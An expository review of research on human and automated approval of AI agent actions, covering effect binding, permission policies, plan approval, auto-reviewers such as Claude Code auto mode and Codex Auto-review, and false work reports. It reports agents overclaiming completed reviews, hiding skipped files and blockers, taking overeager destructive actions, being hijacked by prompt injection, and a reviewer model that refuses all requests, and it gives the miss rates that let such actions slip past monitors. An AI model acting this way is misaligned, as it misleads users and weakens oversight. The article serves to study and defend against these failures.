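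The harness also has to work out the combined effect before it can show it to the user. To do this, the researchers built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a user would get no warning about the rest.

### Actions that change after approval

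Approval doesn't protect even a well-informed user if the harness runs something other than what they approved. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval works only if it is bound to the exact action that runs and a compromised agent can't produce it.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent has been compromised, and it adds a blind copy to an outside address, then describes the action as sending the report to the boss. The description is true but omits the blind copy, so a user who sees only the description has no reason to refuse.

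*Effect binding* ties the user's consent to the exact effect they saw. In the researchers' design, the tool call first goes to a gateway on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, Δ, that includes every detail, and computes a digest *h*(Δ), a short fingerprint that changes if any detail does. It writes the approval card from Δ, so the outside address appears beside the boss's. When the user approves the card on their phone, the phone signs the digest. The gateway then runs its stored copy of the call, only once. If the agent submits an altered call Δ′, *h*(Δ′) doesn't match *h*(Δ) and the gateway refuses it.

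European payment rules already require something similar. The code that approves an online payment must work only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

Many tools for building agents don't guarantee that the action a user approves is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of these tools and could test for this guarantee in eight approval mechanisms. In four of the eight, someone could change the action after it was approved but before it ran. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever details the saved job contains when it resumes, so anyone with access to that job could replace an approved payment with a different one.

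In scripted attacks, changing an action after approval worked every time when the approval wasn't bound to the action, and never against the researchers' design. That result is nearly true by definition. It is harder to know whether the approver will notice something wrong on the card the gateway shows them. In tests where the agent lied about what it was doing, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against a simulated approver who saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time against one who compared the gateway's card with the task.

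However, the card also included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. When a simulated approver believed the explanation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, as if the card weren't there. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. An agent's reassuring summary may do more harm than good in an approval prompt.

The researchers also gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part in any of these tests, so nobody knows how often a busy user would spot the extra address. An agent could also still wear users down with repeated requests. Even when the number of requests was limited, an agent that flooded a simulated person with them got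 its attack approved 45% to 60% of the time.

Binding also wouldn't have helped the user with the invoices, because that user needed to know where the file's contents came from. The card would have correctly shown report.csv and the auditor, and the gateway would have sent exactly the file the user approved.

### Rules written in advance

If people make poor decisions when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

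One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

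The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown, while people who saw every action approved 40%. Part of this gap may be because anyone who had written "never" didn't get a prompt. But that can't explain all of it, because the rule-writers let more overreach through in total. They may have assumed that an action had passed a check before it reached them, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

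Some of these approvals may not be failures, since the user authorized the action and may have wanted it. For example, 30 of 34 people in the group that saw everything let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the offer. But other approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day began, participants judged a few sample actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer was later prompted about something they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

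In the group that had the model, it flagged all seven overreaching actions for review, but people still approved 46% of them. Detecting a bad action doesn't help much if the person asked to review it then approves it.

Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, so people might be stricter with their own accounts. The study also took only about 11 minutes, and people might get more careless over a month of prompts. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a system protects you.

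A firm rule can work when the user can't think of any exceptions. Both actions that read private information went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose "never", though they couldn't have known what would come up.

### Approving a plan

Another way to reduce prompts is to have the user approve a plan before the work starts, which takes one decision instead of dozens. Claude Code's users seem to engage with plans, but a plan can look sensible and still be wrong.

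In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting alarms. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both and some neither. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. The researchers counted a participant's trust as calibrated if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

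Depending on the group, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust when the plans were correct, but only 3% to 27% did when the plans were flawed. Most people believed whatever plan they saw, so their trust was calibrated only when the plan was correct. The flawed plans were neatly numbered and covered most of the task, and one participant wrote that they could find no "space for improvement".

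Editing the plan didn't reliably help. In a currency exchange task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% did with editing. But people also damaged correct plans. When they could edit the plan for setting alarms, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

Correcting the agent during the work was somewhat more useful. On a trip-planning task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, even though its plan was correct. About 5% of participants got a correct result when the agent worked alone, compared with about 22% of those who could step in. This was the only task with a clear benefit. Taking part in either stage also made the work more tiring.

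The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. Their plans may not be easier to check, though, because the remaining errors may be harder to see. Some of the flaws involved the format the agent needed, which an ordinary user could hardly be expected to know. Users are good at judging whether a plan matches what they want, but much less reliable at judging whether it will work.

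### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

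These are self-reports and should probably be treated with caution, like the claims of the pilots who insisted they would never shut down an engine on a false alert. One interviewee admitted to not reading everything because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Their descriptions are a better guide to which requests get their attention. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Nearly all are relatively comfortable with read-only access, and 82% are more willing to agree when the agent works in an isolated environment. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% would never let it see email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine.

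These people mostly weigh how far an action reaches, whether it fits the task and whether they can undo it. Deleting a file that has a backup worries them much less than a system change they can't reverse. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that prompts state whether the user can undo an action, and how. They also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because a user who clicks "allow" fifty times may be tired or in a hurry rather than expressing a preference.

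A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected his refusals. An agent refused access to a password file might reasonably look for a way to finish without the password, but the user may have meant for it to drop the whole approach. Until prompts let users choose between these two meanings, a user who wants the agent to drop the approach would do well to say so explicitly.

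When the agent asks also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end of a task as the dominant practice in current agents. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way, since an early error can spread through the rest of the task and force a restart.

### Which approvals are worth asking for

An approval prompt is worth showing only if the loss it prevents is greater than the value of the user's time. With the earlier 2% error rate and $5,000 payments, a user who catches only 13.6% of the agent's errors still saves an average of $13.60 per prompt, for perhaps $2 worth of time. On the $50 hotel booking, the same prompt saves about 14 cents.

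This sum also leaves out the chance that each prompt makes the user less likely to catch an error at the next one. In Turan's model, one extra prompt to a reviewer who is already tiring lowers their chance of catching a later error by two percentage points. For a $5,000 payment, that adds $2 to the expected loss. If ten such payments follow a needless question about a hotel, the question adds $20 to the expected loss, besides the time it took to answer. The exact numbers are invented, but the effect is probably real, and the harm falls on the most important decisions.

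An agent should ask before taking actions that the user can't undo, especially those that spend a lot of money or reach other people. If a 500-action job has only about four irreversible actions, as Anthropic's figures suggest, a user could read detailed prompts for all four in a little over two minutes. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with its testers' results, because an engineer checking one database change is doing something quite different from a tester clicking through a fiftieth prompt.

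The user should also be equipped to make the decision. Users know whether a client should receive a particular message, but many can't tell whether a line of code will delete the wrong folder. For code like that, an enforced limit, a backup or an automated reviewer is a better defence than asking the user. If the harness has to ask, it should show which files the code would delete and whether a backup exists.

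An agent tidying someone's inbox should read, label and archive messages without asking. Before it permanently deletes any, it should show the user a single list of them. Before it sends a reply, it should show the full text and every recipient. If the user can think of no reason for the agent to forward mail to a new address, they should forbid it instead of choosing "ask".

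## Letting a second model approve actions

An automated reviewer judges the agent's riskier actions before they run, which spares the user most approval prompts. Anthropic described its version for Claude Code, called auto mode, in March 2026. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later release made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

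### Which actions reach the reviewer

When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and put the fix online, the harness sorts each tool call into one of three tiers.

Actions in the first tier run without review. This tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and specific commands the user has already allowed by rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

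Edits to files inside the project folder, the second tier, also run without review. Reviewing every edit would slow down ordinary programming, and Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect these edits later through version control such as Git.

Everything else goes to the reviewer, including operating system commands, web requests, changes outside the project and jobs handed to other agents. So the agent can read and rewrite the faulty code without review, but it needs the reviewer's approval to run the command that puts the fix online.

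### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls because they could contain instructions that a stranger planted in a web page or file. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

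Anthropic tried two alternatives. A reviewer that also saw the explanations and results did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, a reviewer that doesn't see the results can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

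The reviewer is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a fix. More than twenty default rules list what to block, such as mass deletions and switching off logs, and users can add exceptions and name the services they trust. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. The reviewer is meant to refuse these even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

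### Two stages and what follows a block

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic uses the slower reasoning only for actions the first stage blocks.

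The two stages make different errors:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first one stopped. It therefore removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

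When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The work continues, so after a false alarm the agent usually needs one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running in an automated process with nobody to ask, the harness ends the run.

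This tolerance for false alarms is necessary because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones. Even with a false alarm rate of only 0.4%, it would also stop about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes.

### The 17% that get through

The 52 overeager actions came from real sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. A *miss rate* is the share of dangerous or unauthorized actions that a check lets through. Here it was 17%, or about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

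In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent tries to overwrite the shared history of those changes. The reviewer identifies this as destructive but treats the user's request as consent. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

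*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, gives a more extreme example of how much the user's words matter. Auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction for the action was in the user's own message. Users would mostly want this, but it also means they should be careful about pasting other people's text into their requests.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how much an error costs. Suppose the reviewer adds no cost and catches 83% of the errors made by the payment agent, which has a 2% error rate. If an error costs $500, the reviewer raises the average value of a job from −$0.20 to $8.10. If an error costs $5,000, the value rises from −$90.20 to −$7.20, so the user still shouldn't delegate the job. These figures are optimistic because the reviewer checks for dangerous or unauthorized actions and may miss a permitted payment for the wrong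 amount.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Unlike its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions involved real work. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and the difference appeared at every level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

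These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show how likely harm is in an ordinary session. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, for example, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have done slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and if they preferred manual approval for work on live systems, it would look more dangerous than it is. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than the approvals people actually give, but it can't establish that. To find out, Anthropic would have to assign users to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

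Two outside organizations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, reported its first results, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught.

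Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the same models resisted nearly as well with permission checks turned off, with an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeding, so the test mostly measures the models' own resistance and shows very little about what the reviewer adds. Because ten runs of one scenario aren't independent tests, the rule of three has to be applied to the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts. It gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of such scenarios that would work.

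### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex relies more on an enforced limit. The agent works in a sandbox, and a reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

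The Codex reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually gets the agent's messages to the user and the results of tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt, which the reviewer checks again.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and 99.3% of invented prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code or sending data out. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against a Codex agent with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. The sandbox may account for part of that improvement. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test. Actions inside the sandbox don't go to the reviewer,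 so it can't protect a file if the user keeps the only copy there.

### When the user never stated the limit

Auto mode did much worse on AmPermBench, a benchmark from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. Each task puts things the user wants changed next to similar things that the agent should leave alone.

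Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized actions. Many of them never reached the reviewer, because it doesn't check edits inside the project folder, and these made up 93 of the agent's 253 actions. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting something, it often edited a file in that folder that listed the stored data. Anthropic skips these edits on the assumption that a programmer can inspect them before they matter, which doesn't hold if the file controls a live system. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose the hardest cases.

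Seven months later, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of unauthorized actions. They did not block unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

The researchers then looked at why each of the 143 actions counted as unauthorized, and found that 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The benchmark counts only the user's own files as authorized, but nobody told the agent or the reviewer. It seems harsh to call this a failure of judgment. The reviewer could have blocked the action because the request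 was vague, as Anthropic's instructions suggest, but the same request also covered the files the user did want deleted.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request. For the old files, it limited the agent to those in the test environment that belonged to the user and to one part of the software. They sent the same recorded actions back to the reviewers:

| Product | Unauthorized actions approved | With the limit stated | Authorized actions blocked | With the limit stated |
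|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents benefited even more. When they restarted the tasks with the limit stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. The sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a hurried user's might not be. Still, a user who writes "archive only newsletters, and only those older than a month" may gain more from that sentence than from the reviewer.

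A stated limit works only if the reviewer enforces it. The Codex reviewer rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 30 unauthorized actions low for authorization and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them, usually explaining that the effect would be small or reversible.

### Can a reviewer tell permission from its absence?

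In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers can tell if an action is authorized when they have the relevant facts. Each of the fifty scenarios keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed because a manager has delegated the power to make it, or forbidden because the manager has withdrawn that power. A reviewer that always blocks refunds or never blocks them gets half the cases wrong.

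Two of the eight reviewers in the study were right on all 160 test cases, so some current models can do this. The reviewers were openly available models and safety filters, and the study didn't test Claude Code or Codex. Other reviewers did badly. A filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because the text of an unauthorized refund isn't harmful.

Some reviewers looked strict only because the system blocked an action by default when they failed to give a usable answer. One model, asked to give its decision in a complicated format, allowed no forbidden actions in one run, but it had given no usable answer in 58 of the 80 forbidden cases. It completed only ten of the 80 permitted actions. In a run where software enforced the format, the model still allowed no forbidden actions and completed 71 permitted ones.

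Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they gave Claude Code's review requests to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell from ten in 24 to one. The model also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions in another set of tasks, up from 23. For Codex and Qwen Code, stronger models from the same company didn't reduce misses.

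### Two models with the same blind spot

A user who relies on an automated reviewer has to trust two models instead of one. Both often come from the same company and may have learned from similar data, so the reviewer might approve an action for the same reason that the agent proposed it. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used the same model in both roles.

If an agent proposes an unauthorized action in a share *p* of jobs and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those actions, an unauthorized action gets through in a share *pm* of jobs. With *p* at 2% and *m* at 17%, that is about one job in 300. But *m* has to be the miss rate for the actions this agent proposes. If the two models share every blind spot, *m* is 100% and the reviewer catches none of them, however well it does on other tests. Claude agents proposed Anthropic's 52 actions and a Claude model reviewed them, so the 17% already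 includes some of the effect of shared blind spots. It can't include mistakes that the employees also overlooked.

One reply is that the reviewer has a narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, so it may treat a permission check as one more obstacle. The reviewer has no incentive to finish the task and only decides whether an action should run. This argument addresses overeagerness well but honest mistakes less well, because a reviewer that reads an ambiguous request the same way as the agent will make the same mistake.

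The other reply is that the reviewer sees different information. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it. But withholding information can also make a reviewer miss unauthorized actions. Yang and colleagues stated the limits to a range of models and asked them to review job cancellations. The models missed 60% of the unauthorized ones because the command contained only a job number. When they also saw the earlier tool results, which showed whose job it was, they missed 4%.

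*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the information a reviewer lacks can matter more than whether it and the agent come from the same company. The researchers ran auto mode with an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai and a reviewer from OpenAI. The agent had to run ordinary-looking project tools, some of which also deleted or overwrote files they shouldn't have. The command "make clean", for example, normally removes temporary files, but a file in the project decides what it actually deletes. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the 102 dangerous tasks, although the two models came from different companies. When the researchers kept both models but ran each command in a sandbox first and showed the reviewer what had changed, harm fell to 6.9%. These rates don't apply to auto mode as Anthropic ships it, with its own models, but a Claude reviewer that sees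 only "make clean" also can't tell what the command will delete.

The remedy is to give the reviewer facts that ordinary software has gathered, without the agent's account of them. Anthropic has started to do this. Its reviewer now receives information on any unsaved work before judging a command that could discard it, and on whether the destination is public before judging an upload. Running commands in a sandbox first goes further, but it works only for effects that the sandbox can contain and undo, which excludes sending an email.

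A reviewer from another company, or a third model, helps only if it catches errors that the other models miss. On 1,215 formal permission requests, Jing and colleagues found that adding a strong reviewer to a weak one removed 260 of the weak reviewer's 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight correct ones. Adding a different reviewer to the strong one removed its single wrong approval but also blocked 171 requests that the strong one had rightly allowed.

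Neither reply covers a misaligned agent that hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make its requests look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. A second model from the same company could also share the flaw that made the first one misaligned.

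## Checking the work and the agent's report of it

An automated reviewer checks whether an agent's actions are permitted, not whether they achieve what the user wanted, so it can judge every action correctly even when the job is unfinished. Most users read the agent's completion report to find out whether they got what they wanted, because it is short, arrives without their asking, and seems to cover everything they need to know.

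An agent's report is the weakest evidence users have about its work, because the agent they are checking wrote it. An agent that misunderstands a request will do the wrong work and then describe it as what the user asked for. The report can't confirm the result, because the same misunderstanding produced both.

### False claims in programmers' sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for false reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They started with cases where a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent conceded the point or corrected the claim. Agents sometimes apologize for things they got right, so the researchers also compared each disputed claim with the record of what the agent had done. The records were clear enough to classify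 339 claims, but another 56 remained unresolved.

In one case, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing, and the agent said it had added code to create them. It had, but the routine that ran the code skipped every instruction that began with a comment. All of them did, so the routine created no tables, and the user got the same errors after restarting the program.

The researchers sorted the claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

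| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It said a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It named one component as the cause of a silent audio player without having isolated the cause |
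| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new version "deployed and healthy" because an older version had passed a health check |

These reports often described real work. Before reporting "Done", the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a user who checked only whether it had done any work would have been satisfied.

Overstated success may be so common here partly because of how the researchers found their cases. Users soon notice a feature that doesn't work, but they rarely recount the items on a to-do list. To estimate how often reports go wrong, the researchers checked a separate random sample of 435 work reports against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. Some of these claims were minor, and an unsupported claim may still be true. The programmers had also chosen to publish their sessions, so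 other people's agents may do better or worse.

Yang, He and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same records but only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A user who asks a second model to check a report should therefore give it the full record and have it go through the claims one at a time. The researchers warn that their own labels may share some of FaithDetector's errors.

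### Claiming to have read every file

Real sessions don't show whether an agent could have finished the job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs they could finish. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each of which involves reviewing a collection of files. Agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security, review infrastructure settings, and decide whether a payments service was ready to release.

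Every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once, and nothing was missing or broken. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each of the five reviews 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line found only in that file reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Another model then read what the agent had delivered and classified what it disclosed about the gap:

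| Model | Runs that left a file untouched | Of those, claimed a full review | Didn't disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
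| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Overall, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading: the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a full review falsely, but it usually didn't mention the gap either. In a further experiment with six of the models, agents read more files when they were required to share the work among sub-agents, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

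The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could count how many the agents missed. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to finish the review.

These rates don't describe ordinary jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the collections demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. Several of the models also have successors.

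The successors haven't solved the problem, however. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, though some remain, and people who use the models in other software don't get the instructions.

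Users can write a similar instruction themselves, asking the agent to list anything that blocked it and anything it skipped or didn't check. This will sometimes help, but when OverclaimBench asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, most of those whose reviews had gaps didn't report them.

### False reports and lies

An agent's false report is a lie only if the agent believes it to be false and makes it in order to mislead someone. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by counting an agent as overclaiming if its final message contradicts evidence it already had, whatever the reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses a more loaded term in the section heading "Blocker Deception".

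An agent could claim to have read sixty files because it had lost track of which ones it opened. It may also have learned in training to sound as if it had finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways it could learn this. If the people or models that grade an agent's work during training can't tell a completed job from a convincing summary, they will reward the summary. Or the training jobs may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned that a report could differ from the work. The researchers didn't test either explanation, and neither requires the agent to plan to deceive anyone.

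Still, agents' honesty seems to depend on their circumstances. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models in 28 professional scenarios, each with neutral versions and versions that encouraged deception, for example through pressure or an incentive. The models' tendency to deceive varied substantially with the task and the conditions, and a model that rarely deceived in the neutral versions could do so more often in the others.

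Users usually can't tell from a false report whether the agent was mistaken or lying, but they don't need to know that to catch it. If the agent says it read a file it never opened, the record of its tool calls will show that it didn't. Asking "Are you sure?" is less dependable, because an agent that made a mistake may look again and correct it, but one that is concealing something may repeat the claim. Users should therefore choose checks whose outcome doesn't depend on the agent's answer.

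### People deceived through their own agent

An attacker who has taken control of an agent through prompt injection can also influence its report. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice. They recruited 303 people, most of them frequent AI users, and had each do three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised.

In one task, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a tampered questionnaire skewed a medical report. An AI travel agent inflated one company's price to push people towards a competitor, and a coding assistant recommended a malicious package. A mail agent sent private information to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. The remaining tasks involved a cover letter, a code assessment, a web search, and appointments and travel bookings.

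Each participant saw one of three warnings. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Across all three groups, 14.1% of people noticed something, and fewer could explain what had gone wrong. Those who could explain it made up 2.7% of the group with the opening notice and 17.2% of the group with the alert. Three-quarters of the people who got the alert noticed nothing, and a real product would also have to detect that the output was suspicious before showing an alert.

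The ranking of the warnings is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

The alert seems to have helped most when people could check the output quickly. Compared with the opening notice, it raised the share of people who noticed something from 6% to 40% for the cover letter and from 10% to 50% for the web search. The share rose less for the travel booking (8% to 15%) and the mail task (9% to 15%). If the alert group had 60 people, about 20 did each task, so 15% is only three people. But the pattern is plausible, since anyone can reread a letter in a minute, while checking a fare means searching again elsewhere.

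Reminders and alerts also often increased trust in the agent among people who missed the attack. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Technical expertise didn't help either. Among people who saw only the opening notice, none of the IT professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8% of other users, although these groups were small.

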